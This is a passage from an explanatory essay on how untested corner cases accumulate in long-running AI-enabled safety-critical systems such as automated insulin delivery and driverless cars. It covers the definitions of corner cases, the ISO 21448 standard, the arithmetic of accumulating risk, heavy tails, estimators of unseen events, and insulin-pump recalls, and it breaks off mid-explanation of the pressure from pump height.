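# Long-term operation of AI systems that people's safety depends on, and why untested situations accumulate

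## The systems and the meaning of "corner case"

A human-centric critical system is one that senses, advises or acts around a person whose safety depends on it. Examples include automated insulin delivery, driverless cars and stroke monitoring, all of which now use artificial intelligence for part of their work. People expect to rely on these systems for years, during which the systems will encounter situations that nobody tested. It is an open question whether those situations accumulate or run out as manufacturers find and repair them.

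Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes wears an automated insulin system. She eats dinner, enters the amount of carbohydrate into the pump, takes the dose it calculates, and exercises hard straight afterwards. Exercise makes the body respond more strongly to insulin, so a dose that suited the meal is now too large, and her blood glucose can fall to a dangerous level (hypoglycaemia). This can happen even though the sensor read correctly, the pump delivered the dose it had calculated, and she followed the instructions.

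Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS*, give this case as an example of a corner case. (A CPS, or cyber-physical system, uses software to control something physical.) They argue that long use exposes such systems to corner cases, in which nobody can be sure how the system will behave, and that some of these will end in harm. They name four causes: design flaws, limited resources for testing, the computational limits of testing methods, and unforeseen uses that arise from how people interact with the system. They propose a mathematical model of the individual user, which is kept up to date with sensor data and which engineers can search for corner cases in simulation.

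The paper does not count how often corner cases occur, and its experiments test the compression of heart signals. The closest it comes to evidence is a remark that users of automated insulin systems spend much time with high glucose after meals, in direct proportion to how much they eat. The authors take this as a sign of use cases unseen in testing. That inference is weak, since a bigger meal would probably raise glucose for longer even if testers had covered meals of every size. The thesis is plausible, but it needs support from elsewhere.

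### How the systems work

Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump. The sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the tissue fluid. The algorithm predicts blood glucose about 30 minutes ahead and calculates an infusion rate that should keep it within normal limits. The pump delivers the insulin, and the cycle repeats. A companion paper, *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026), describes a research version in which the algorithm runs on a phone. This algorithm accounts for how fast glucose is changing and how much insulin is still active from earlier doses. It aims for 90 to 120 mg/dL by day and 100 to 120 by night, and has the pump deliver a very small dose every 5 minutes.

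The AI in this loop predicts glucose and doses insulin. It cannot predict meals, and insulin under the skin acts slowly, so the user has to announce each meal. She guesses the carbohydrate content, a calculator converts the guess into a bolus (a single larger dose), and she tells the pump to deliver it. In the research version, she can also add a correction of up to 2 units when her glucose is above 150 mg/dL. If she forgets to announce a meal, the pump delivers no meal dose and her glucose rises. If the dose is too large, the pump can stop adding insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered.

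*Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2023) calls systems that involve the user in both these ways "human-in-the-loop" and "human-in-the-plant". The user is in the loop because she supplies inputs. In control engineering, the plant is whatever the controller acts on, which here is her body.

Type 1 diabetes is permanent, so a person may use a system like this around the clock for decades. Ngabonziza and colleagues put the life of a glucose sensor at a week, and although newer sensors last longer, users still replace them regularly. "Long term" therefore refers to how long a person uses the system, rather than how long its parts last. At one dosing decision every 5 minutes, the algorithm makes 288 a day and about 105,000 a year.

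A driverless car also runs a loop, which *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) divides into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the objects around the car. Prediction estimates where those objects will go next, planning chooses a path among them, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Machine learning does much of the perception. Planning long relied on more conventional software, according to *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), though some newer systems learn the whole process from sensor data to steering.

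The people in a driverless car do far less than a pump user does. A passenger chooses the destination but can still cause trouble. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the examples of accidentally blocking a sensor or hitting a switch. In a partly automated car, the driver has to watch the road or at least be ready to take over. Operators of fully driverless cars partly replace that driver with people in a control room, who can view the camera images and advise on a way forward when the software cannot interpret a scene.

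Each such car has an operating domain, meaning the streets, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. A single car serves for years, but the service may have no planned end, since the operator can replace vehicles and update software. Exposure adds up with every mile the fleet drives, so a situation that one car encounters once in a century may occur every week somewhere in a large fleet.

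Stroke monitoring covers several very different devices. A stroke damages the brain when a blood vessel is blocked or bleeds. Some software looks for a blocked artery on a scan and alerts the stroke team, and some looks for bleeding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for bleeding that analyses a CT scan of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flag and decides what to do. A hospital runs this software on many scans for years, though a patient may encounter it only once.

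Heart-rhythm monitors check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. A worn monitor can record continuously for a week or two. A monitor implanted under the skin can run for three years, detect episodes of at least two minutes and report to a base station daily, according to Ngabonziza and colleagues, whose figures come from a manufacturer's page about one older model. The wearer has little to do except keep the base station within reach.

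Movement sensors take more effort to use. A wrist or ankle sensor can detect sudden weakness on one side, or track how a weakened arm recovers during rehabilitation, but only if the person wears it and keeps it charged. None of these stroke devices acts on the body by itself. They do harm when a warning is missed or late, or when a false warning leads to unnecessary treatment, and a clinician usually reviews the output before treating the patient. When an automated system gives a wrong dose of insulin or steers a car the wrong way, there is no such check, or it comes too late.

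### What counts as a corner case

A corner case here is a situation, often a rare combination of conditions, in which the system's behaviour was not tested or could not be established. This includes situations that engineers analysed without reaching a firm answer. Verification software often has to approximate the set of states that a system can reach, and for some starting conditions the approximation leaves it unclear whether the system stays safe. Ngabonziza and colleagues also count these starting conditions as corner cases.

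Researchers in automated driving have argued over the term "corner case" more than anyone else. Rahmani and colleagues report one proposal, by Vater and colleagues, to distinguish it from "edge case" by the number of parameters involved. An edge case pushes a single parameter to an extreme, such as exceptionally poor visibility. A corner case combines several conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking. Dinner followed by a hard run fits this description well. Under an older definition by Koopman and colleagues, an edge case is rare for any one vehicle but will happen often enough across a full fleet to be a problem.

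*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, defines the terms differently. In its account, a corner case combines normal operating parameters with a rare or unusual condition, and it becomes an edge case only if the combination is both uncommon and novel. The two accounts contradict each other, and many papers use the words as synonyms. The choice of definition matters little for safety, because a single extreme and an odd combination are equally dangerous if nobody knows what the system will do.

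It is more useful to define corner cases by where the oddity lies in what the system perceives. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) offered an early definition, in which a corner case exists when a relevant object that the system cannot predict appears in a relevant location. This covers a child running into the road but leaves out fog. Breitenstein and colleagues then proposed five levels of corner case, which *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) orders from easiest to hardest to detect.

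| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values in part or all of the image | Overexposure across much of the picture |
| Domain | The general look of the surroundings | Fog, or a city the system has not seen |
| Object | One thing in the scene | An unfamiliar animal |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar things | A known object where it does not belong |
| Scenario | The course of events over several images | A pedestrian steps out from behind a car |

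Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme to radar and lidar. They also added a hardware level for sensor errors, which *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) describes. The taxonomy concerns perception on the road, but its top level also applies to insulin. Every glucose reading in the dinner example may look ordinary, but the order of events is dangerous, and a program that examined one reading at a time would miss it.

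Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that all of this rests on examples, and on examples that people find difficult. One earlier paper lists a traffic jam as an anomaly. Yet the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which drive themselves under limited conditions, operated only in traffic jams by Schmidt and colleagues' account. They propose a definition that depends on the training data instead. Let D be the set of observations, with their labels, that the makers collected, and let P be the distribution of that set. A new observation x with label y is a corner case if and only if

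P(x, y) ≈ 0,

which is to say that the data contain almost nothing like it. They distinguish semantic corner cases, where something new appears in an otherwise familiar scene, from covariate ones, where the things are familiar but the whole input looks different, as it does in fog for a system that trained only in clear weather.

The definition is useful because two people with the same data should reach the same verdict. But it also implies that a situation stops being a corner case once examples of it enter the data, which makes it too lenient as a test of safety. A car may have trained on thousands of foggy images and still detect objects poorly in fog, and the formula measures what the makers collected rather than how the car will behave. Schmidt and colleagues also concede that the definition misses some scenario-level cases, because the information that matters is not in any single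 image.

A corner case differs from an outlier, or anomaly, which is a piece of data far from the expected values. An outlier can be harmless, like the odd object Rahmani and colleagues mention that is well away from anywhere the car could drive. A corner case may also contain no outlier, if every value in it is normal and only the combination is new.

A component fault is a part that no longer does what its designers intended, such as a cracked reservoir or a dead camera. Corner cases can arise even when every part works, as the dinner example shows. A fault is also a corner case when the part fails in a way nobody has seen before, because the rest of the system then has to cope with a situation nobody tested. For the same reason, Heidecker's hardware level doesn't cleanly separate faults from corner cases.

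Drift is a change over time in the people, equipment or surroundings that makes earlier test results less applicable. It is a process that can produce the situations called corner cases. The National Academies explain that engineers usually argue for a system's safety by assuming it will operate in environments like those they considered during design. Drift makes that assumption less likely to hold. For example, when electric scooters first appeared on the streets, they were new but not especially rare, and cars tested before then had not been tested around them.

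### Known and unknown

An unknown unknown is a failure that nobody has tested for in the system and nobody has seen before in its field of application. The definition comes from Maity and colleagues' "error lattice," which sorts errors into four groups by whether anyone has tested the system for them and whether anyone in the field has seen them before.

| In this system / in the field | Meaning | Examples |
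|---|---|---|
| Known / known | A targeted safeguard prevents serious failures, and the field knows about it | Glucose-sensor error; errors in an aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor |
| Known / unknown | A safeguard exists but often fails, in this system and in others | Alerts that predict low glucose; object detection in partly automated cars |
| Unknown / known | The field knows the error, but this system has no safeguard | A safeguard for the aircraft control software MCAS, disabled for buyers who opted out |
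| Unknown / unknown | Nobody tested for the error or had seen it in the field | The insulin-cartridge error in Medtronic's 670G pump, before it first occurred |

The second row does not quite fit the paper's own questions. Everyone who works on driving automation has seen object detection fail, so the field already knows of the error. The field lacks a safeguard that works reliably across systems, and the paper's figure describes the cell in those terms. The lattice therefore mixes whether people know of an error with whether they can deal with it. It is still useful because it shows how an error can change position. A maker may adopt a safeguard that others already have, or a safeguard that works for one system may spread through the field.

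Maity and colleagues study only two sources of unknown unknowns: user actions that nobody modelled, and hidden faults in sensors or actuators. The cartridge error shows how the two can combine. On their account, it held back insulin without leaving a trace in the pump's logs. The user would see only that her glucose stayed high and would try to correct it, perhaps by announcing a meal she had not eaten (a "phantom meal"). The delayed insulin and the extra insulin would then arrive together. In their simulations, the cartridge problem alone never took glucose below the safety limit of 70 mg/dL, but the problem combined with a phantom meal did. The simulations do not show how often this combination occurs in real use.

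The international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), known as SOTIF, sorts situations in another way. It deals with hazards from a vehicle whose electronics have no fault, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers the faults. In SOTIF, a "functional insufficiency" means that the specification left something out or the system does not perform well enough. A "triggering condition" in the surroundings, or in the way someone uses the vehicle, turns that insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. A low sun that blinds a camera would be such a condition.

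The scope includes misuse that the makers could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention or who thinks a function is on when it is off. According to ISO, it also includes remote assistance that can lead to hazards. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. ISO's 2021 draft gives an example of such abuse, in which a driver puts an artificial hand on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for a real one.

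The standard places every relevant scenario in one of four areas:

- Area 1 holds scenarios that are known and not hazardous.
- Area 2 holds scenarios that are known and hazardous.
- Area 3 holds scenarios that are unknown and hazardous.
- Area 4 holds scenarios that are unknown and not hazardous.

Engineers have to evaluate the known hazards and reduce their risk by changing the design. For the unknown hazards, they have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* that the size of an area represents how many scenarios it contains, not how risky they are. One common, deadly scenario can carry more risk than a thousand rare, mild ones.

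A successful search moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. For example, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) used AI software to generate awkward layouts for a learned navigation policy and found triggers including dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point. Engineers can then use the layouts for further training and testing. However, the search does not reveal how much is left in area 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no method or metric for the size of the hazardous set.

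*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes the standard more sharply. It accepts that the standard expects engineers to find scenarios by repeated experiment, but objects that the standard presumes a complete-enough specification before the vehicle goes into service. The 2022 edition partly answers this with a new clause on the operation phase, which requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that such monitoring can check the accuracy of the risk estimate made at release. The criticism still applies, because the decision to release a vehicle comes before there is any field data to check the estimate against.

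ISO 21448 does not apply to insulin pumps or scan software, but its distinctions are useful for both. Doctors have long known that exercise makes insulin act more strongly, so the dinner example that Ngabonziza and colleagues use to illustrate corner cases is a known hazard in the standard's terms. In the lattice, it falls under errors that the field knows, whether or not a given pump has a safeguard. Nobody had tested the particular combination of dose, timing, effort and person, but the example is not an unknown unknown. It calls for a workable safeguard, while an unknown unknown has to be discovered before anyone can design one.

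### The argument

The claim that untested situations accumulate over a system's life can be set out in five premises.

1. **Testing leaves a remainder.** Testers can try only a selection of situations. Cars and similar systems work in what Rueß and Burton call an open context, an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to say what the system should do in every set of conditions. As recently as 2026, *CUBICS* (2026) cited a survey in which methods of risk assessment still struggled with rare and unknown scenarios.
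2. **The remainder has a positive rate.** Some of the untested situations do occur in use, and some of those cause harm, so the expected number of harmful events per hour, mile or dose is above zero.
3. **Long use multiplies exposure.** The more hours, miles or doses there are, the likelier it is that at least one such event happens.
4. **Change adds new cases.** Bodies age, habits shift and manufacturers update software. On the roads, new kinds of vehicle and new ways of interacting bring scenarios that did not exist before, as *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) observes.
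5. **Repair may not keep up.** Someone has to notice an untested situation, understand it, correct the system and get the correction to every user, and new cases may arrive faster than that.

The paper by Ngabonziza and colleagues relies mostly on the first three. It mentions that physiology and exercise habits change, but the central step in its argument is that even an unlikely case may occur if use continues long enough. This supports the conclusion that some users will meet a corner case, but it does not show that the number of corner cases grows. If a system had a fixed number of untested situations at release, and each one led to a lasting repair when it first occurred, long use would reduce that number, and an old system would be safer than a new one.

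Whether the stock grows depends on the last two premises. Let U be the number of untested harmful situations, a the number that change adds each year, and r the fraction of U that the makers find and repair each year. Then U changes at a rate of a − rU. If nothing new arrives, U falls towards zero. If a is positive and both a and r stay constant, U settles at a/r, which may be higher or lower than where it started. U grows without limit only if repair stops or new cases keep arriving at an increasing pace.

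In practice r is unlikely to stay constant. Common situations come to light first, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. If the risk has a heavy tail, meaning that much of it comes from a great many kinds of situation that are each very rare, years of repair may remove the most frequent problems and still leave a large part of the danger.

Even a growing number of untested situations does not by itself make a system unsafe. No system is free of risk, and the National Academies define safety as a level of risk below what society will tolerate, where risk depends on how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A driverless car could face more untested situations each year and still harm fewer people per mile if it handled most of them passably or stopped in time. A count of corner cases therefore cannot show whether a system is safe without an estimate of how often they lead to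 harm.

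## How small risks add up over years of use

How much a small risk grows over years of use is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the chance that one dosing decision leads into a dangerous untested situation, and assume that p never changes and that no decision affects another. A user gets through one decision safely with probability 1 − p, and through n decisions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is very small, this is almost exactly exp(−pn), where exp is the exponential function. The same reasoning works for hours, miles or scans. For a hazard rate λ and an exposure t,

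chance of at least one event = 1 − exp(−λt).

The product λt is the expected number of events. When it is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one event, so 0.01 expected events means a chance of about 1%. With more exposure, the chance levels off towards 100%, but the expected number keeps rising because the same person can have several events.

An insulin algorithm that makes 288 decisions a day makes about 4.2 million in 40 years. Suppose, as an illustration not based on any real device, that one dangerous untested situation arises per 10 million decisions. Each user would then have an expected 0.42 events in 40 years and about a 34% chance of at least one. Among 100,000 users, about 34,000 would have a total of about 42,000 events. Engineers often express such a rate as a mean time between failures, which here is 95 years of continuous use. Although that is longer than anyone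 will wear a pump, about a third of users would have an event within 40 years.

The result depends heavily on the rate. At one situation per 10 billion decisions, a user's lifetime chance would be 0.04%, and 100,000 users could expect 42 events in total. Ngabonziza and colleagues argue that unlikely cases may eventually occur, but this holds for any rate above zero, so it applies equally to a pump that endangers a third of its users and one that endangers 42 in 100,000.

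The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies failure rates to AI and explains that a model can lose accuracy as its input data shift, while a new release may do better than the last. Reliability engineers can account for such changes by replacing λt with the integral of a time-varying rate over the whole period. If repairs halved the failure rate in the insulin example every ten years, the 40-year chance of failure would be about 13% instead of 34%. Mishra and colleagues also mention a model that combines a fixed failure rate with a decreasing one, which would suit a system in which repairs remove some failures and leave others.

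The rate also varies between users. If half of them had events at twice the average rate and the other half had none, the total would still be about 42,000, but 28% of users would have at least one event instead of 34%. The average for the whole population could therefore greatly understate the risk for a woman who often exercises straight after dinner.

### Three meanings of "accumulate"

When people say that corner cases accumulate, they may mean that encounters with the same case add up. A camera blinded by low sun will fail again on the next clear evening. The expected number of such encounters is λt, where λ is the average rate of encounters and t is the time in use. It grows in proportion to use even if there is only one kind of corner case.

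The claim that untested situations accumulate may also mean that the list of known kinds gets longer. If kind i occurs at rate λᵢ, the expected number of kinds that have appeared by exposure t is the sum of 1 − exp(−λᵢt) over all kinds. Common kinds appear early and rare ones late, so the list grows more and more slowly. Each addition leaves one fewer kind to discover, so a maker's list of known corner cases can grow for years while the number of undiscovered ones falls.

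Finally, people who say that untested situations accumulate may mean that change creates new kinds of situations that did not exist when the system went into service. Electric scooters, for example, did this for driverless cars. Only in this last sense does the number of untested situations grow.

A rising number of reported incidents could reflect any of the three. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a 2026 essay on robotaxis, Koopman attributes growing concern about edge cases to expansion, since more vehicles driving more miles in more cities will meet more of them. If a fleet doubled its mileage and nothing else changed, it would report about twice as many incidents, even though each car was as safe as before. Dividing incidents by miles driven corrects for this. It is harder to tell whether a newly reported situation is new to the world or only new to the fleet, especially when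 the fleet has just moved into another city.

### Heavy tails

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that a heavy tail of rare situations limits how much engineers can improve driverless cars by repairing the problems they find. In a talk to a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he compared two cases with the same overall risk of one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first case, 100 kinds of surprise each occur once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers repair them all. In the second case, 100,000 kinds each occur once per 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals 1% of them, and repairing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

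Suppose one system faces ten kinds of dangerous situation, each occurring once per 1,000 hours, and another faces a long tail of 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per million hours. Both systems face one dangerous situation per 100 hours on average. Testers run each system for 10,000 hours, and engineers then fix the system's handling of every kind that appeared. The probability that a kind with rate λ does not appear in t hours is exp(−λt), which is about 1 in 22,000 for each kind the first system faces and 99% for each kind the second faces.

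| | Short list | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds | 10 | 10,000 |
| Risk before testing | 1 event per 100 hours | 1 event per 100 hours |
| Events during the test | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds that appear | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Kinds that appear exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 99 |
| Average risk after repair | 1 event per 2.2 million hours | 1 event per 101 hours |

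Testing removes almost all of the risk from the short list but only about 1% of the risk from the long tail. Halving the long-tail risk would take about 690,000 hours of testing, even if every repair worked and created no new fault.

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (a 2018 post) warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the cars and fixing each failure, and that cars will also need to detect when something unexpected has happened. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards before release might be unaffordable, even when all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough.

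These arguments assume that the tail is heavy, and Koopman's evidence for that is limited. His 2018 slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In the 2026 essay, he reports that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found that there are too many edge cases to catch all of them. This is the judgement of someone who has worked on the problem for about 30 years, not a measurement of how the risk is distributed.

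Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, write that people often discuss the "long tail" without defining it or analysing its properties. They attribute the difficulty to safety-critical events being rare and driving being high-dimensional, meaning that many things can vary at once, and they expect similar problems in medical diagnosis and aerospace. Their explanation makes a heavy tail plausible, since twenty conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations, most of which will be rare. But most combinations of ordinary conditions are harmless, so we can't tell from the number of combinations how much of the danger is in the tail.

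### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers of the short-list system and the long-tail system would both record about 100 events, but the pattern would differ. On the short list the same ten kinds keep recurring, while in the long tail almost every event is new. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses this difference. It takes the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, called singletons, and divides by the exposure:

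rate of events of unseen kinds ≈ singletons / t.

The estimate works because a kind of event with rate λ has probability λt × exp(−λt) of appearing exactly once in t hours. Dividing by t gives λ × exp(−λt), which is the rate of that kind multiplied by the chance that it has not appeared at all. Summing over all kinds shows that the expected number of singletons per hour equals the expected rate of events from kinds still unseen, however many kinds there are. In the long-tail example, 99 singletons in 10,000 hours give 0.0099 events per hour, or one per 101 hours, which matches the risk left after repair.

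In an invented example, a test team logs 40 unsafe events of 12 kinds in 2,000 hours of driving. Three kinds occurred 12, 9 and 7 times, three occurred twice each, and six occurred once. Based on the six kinds that occurred once, the estimated rate of events from unseen kinds is 6/2,000, or about one every 330 hours. Before any repairs, events occurred once every 50 hours, so perfect repair of all 12 kinds would remove about 85% of the risk. The uncertainty is large, since the number of kinds that occurred once could easily have been three or ten by chance.

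Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the method into software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how much of a forest's wildlife a survey has missed. He studied fuzzers, which test software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is like an individual animal, and the path it takes through the software is like its species. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of paths seen exactly once had fallen to 95, and the chance to about 8 in 10 million.

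A tester who judged by the time since the last new path would have reached the opposite conclusion, because that time fell from about 18 minutes to 31 seconds between the same two readings. Because the library never crashed during the week, a crash would have counted as something new, so the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states this rule for errors in general.

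The number of kinds left is harder to estimate. Böhme uses a formula from ecology, Chao1, which puts the number of unseen kinds at about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, 447 paths had been seen once and 70 twice, which gives about 1,430 undiscovered paths. By the end of the week his estimate of the total had settled at 5,408, which implies that only about 460 were undiscovered at 12 hours. For safety, the number of unseen kinds matters less than the rate at which they cause events. Researchers are still refining estimates of that rate. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), for example, proposes an estimator designed to minimise bias and compares it with Good–Turing at different sample sizes.

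Good–Turing is harder to use on a pump or a car than on an image library. Someone has to decide which events count as the same kind. If the team in the invented count treated every combination of street, weather and pedestrian as its own kind, all 40 events would be singletons, and the estimate would imply that testing had taught them nothing. Someone also has to notice the events, and a count based on the logs of Medtronic's 670G pump would have missed its cartridge error. Engineers who fix a problem immediately also have to keep recording the situation that caused it, or every kind will look like a singleton.

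### The coupon-collector calculation

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask when to stop collecting driving data. They sort traffic into scenario types, such as a lane change or another car cutting in, and treat each type as a coupon in the coupon-collector problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to get every coupon at least once. They then add one imaginary type that nobody has seen, give it a probability, and simulate how many scenarios a car would have to record to see every type, including the imaginary one.

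In one invented highway example, a team has recorded 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. To have a 99% chance of seeing every type, including an unseen one that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the team would need 46,561 recordings, fewer than it has. If the unseen type were ten times rarer, the team would need 512,982, about ten times what it has.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, its probability almost entirely determines the number of recordings needed, which is about 3 divided by that probability for 95% confidence or 4.6 divided by it for 99%. Known rare types raise the requirement in the same way. For an imaginary type at 1 in 1,000, three of the four examples need about 3,000 recordings at 95% confidence, but the fourth, a city with many very rare types, needs 46,007. With a heavy tail, each rare type that turns up increases the amount of data needed to call the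 list complete.

Hauer and colleagues take a sufficient sample to mean there is a 99% probability that no type above the chosen threshold is missing. The calculation supports only a weaker claim, that such a type would have had a 99% chance of appearing if it existed. The threshold is also high for safety purposes. If a car went through ten scenarios per mile, a type that made up 1 in 100,000 of them would occur every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for an ordinary driver, and many dangerous situations are far rarer than that.

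Both methods apply only to the conditions that produced the data. Hauer and colleagues note that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios typical of mountains. Böhme's estimate for software has the same limit, since it covers only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A low estimate from daytime trials with healthy adults would reveal little about how well an insulin system works for a child who has a fever at night.

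### Objections

**Events are not independent.** Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that all the cars in a fleet share the same software defects, and that a flood, a clock change or Halloween costumes can affect many cars at once. These links don't change the expected number of events, because averages add up whether or not events are linked, but they can drastically change the timing. If all 42,000 insulin events in the example came from the twice-yearly clock change, there would be about 525 emergencies on each of 80 days. The company could not rely on finding the problem in one user and fixing it before it harmed others.

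One user's dosing decisions also depend on each other. Decisions five minutes apart share the same meal and the same body, so dangerous ones would tend to come in runs. If a typical run lasted 20 decisions, a rate of one dangerous decision per 10 million would mean only one run per 200 million decisions, and the lifetime chance would be about 2% instead of 34%. The example avoids this problem because its rate counts each situation once, however many decisions it covers. Anyone calculating a rate from a pump's log would first have to group the dangerous decisions into runs.

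Many corner cases are harmless, as when a car meets something strange and drives past it. The rate of harm from each kind of situation is how often it occurs multiplied by the chance that it leads to harm. If one in 100 of the dangerous situations in the insulin example caused a serious injury, a user's lifetime chance of injury would be 0.42%, and 100,000 users could expect about 420 injuries. The risk of harm can be much smaller than the risk of meeting a dangerous situation, but it still grows with use. Koopman also argues that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt, because luck can't be relied on every time across a large fleet.

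He compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will almost certainly not include a winner of the grand prize, the one people care about most, because the odds are about 1 in 292 million. Good–Turing has this weakness too. It can estimate how often something new will happen but not how bad it will be, because it counts a new kind of near miss and a new kind of fatal crash equally.

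When a person does the same job instead, the risk also adds up over the years, and it may be larger. RAND, an American research organisation, calculates that human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. At those rates, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years would average about half a reported injury and 0.007 deaths. Similarly, a person who gives up her insulin pump has to work out and inject every dose herself, and she will also make mistakes over 40 years.

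This is a good reason not to reject a system merely because its risks add up, and Koopman accepts part of it. He writes that people run into situations they have never seen before and often cope by sensing that something is odd and slowing down. His test is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and he thinks robotaxis do not yet meet it.

Driverless cars are also hard to compare with human drivers. Koopman (2025), in a mailing-list message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that the human rate varies widely with circumstances, and that each software update or change in the surroundings may make a car's past record a poor guide to its future. Even a correct average doesn't show who gets hurt. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats a net reduction in harm as only the beginning of the case for deployment. Koopman and Widen add that driverless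 cars should not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. A fleet that halved total deaths but killed more pedestrians than human drivers do would not meet their standard.

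## Design flaws that surface late

The calculations so far assume a rate of dangerous situations. Some of these situations come from design mistakes, the first of the four causes that Ngabonziza and colleagues name. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report serious corrections to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes them, so there is a public record of such mistakes.

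A latent design flaw is a mistake or omission present in every unit from the first day that causes harm only under certain conditions. Until those conditions arise, the product works as its makers intended and passes their tests. A flaw that surfaces after ten years can look new even though the product has not changed.

### Flaws, defects and wear

A part that wears out, such as a seal that hardens, is sound when new. Its hazard rate rises with age, and replacing it brings the rate back down. A latent design flaw is as dangerous in a new unit as in an old one, so replacing the unit with another of the same design does not reduce the danger.

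A manufacturing defect affects particular units that do not match the design. Insulet's Omnipod is a small insulin pump that users stick to their skin and replace every few days. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026), Insulet told customers on 12 March 2026 to stop using pods from certain lots because the tubing inside might have a small tear. Insulin could then leak inside the pod instead of reaching the body, in some cases without an alarm. By 17 April, Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths.

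The count of serious injuries had been 18 when Daily Hornet's *Insulet Recalls Omnipod 5 Insulin Pumps After 18 Serious Injuries Reported* covered the announcement. Insulet had since added more lots to the recall, and some users may have recognised the problem only after reading about it. A second recall, in May, covered a wider range of Omnipod models. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* describes a tear in a different place, the short tube just above the skin. Insulet had reported 24 serious injuries from this second defect by 20 May.

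In both recalls, users could check the lot number to find out whether a pod was affected, and pods from other lots were safe to use. Insulet said it had corrected its manufacturing processes and quality controls, Daily Hornet reported. The tears came from manufacturing, but the pod also cannot detect some leaks. This is a limit of its design, and it mattered only once torn pods reached users.

| | Latent design flaw | Manufacturing defect | Wear |
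|---|---|---|---|
| Which units | All units of that design | Particular units or lots | Any unit, as it ages |
| When the danger begins | First day, but only under certain conditions | Usually the first day | After long use |
| Usual remedy | Change the design, software or instructions | Replace the units and correct the process | Replace the part on schedule |

### The height of a pump

In February 2026, Medtronic began a recall of three generations of its MiniMed insulin pumps. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026) explains that all pumps in the Paradigm, 600 and 700 series can deliver too much insulin when they are above the infusion site, where the insulin enters the body, and too little when they are below it. The FDA lists the cause as "Device Design" but may revise this until the recall closes.

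A thin tube full of liquid connects the pump to the body. If one end is higher than the other, the weight of the liquid creates a pressure difference between them:

pressure = density × gravity × height.

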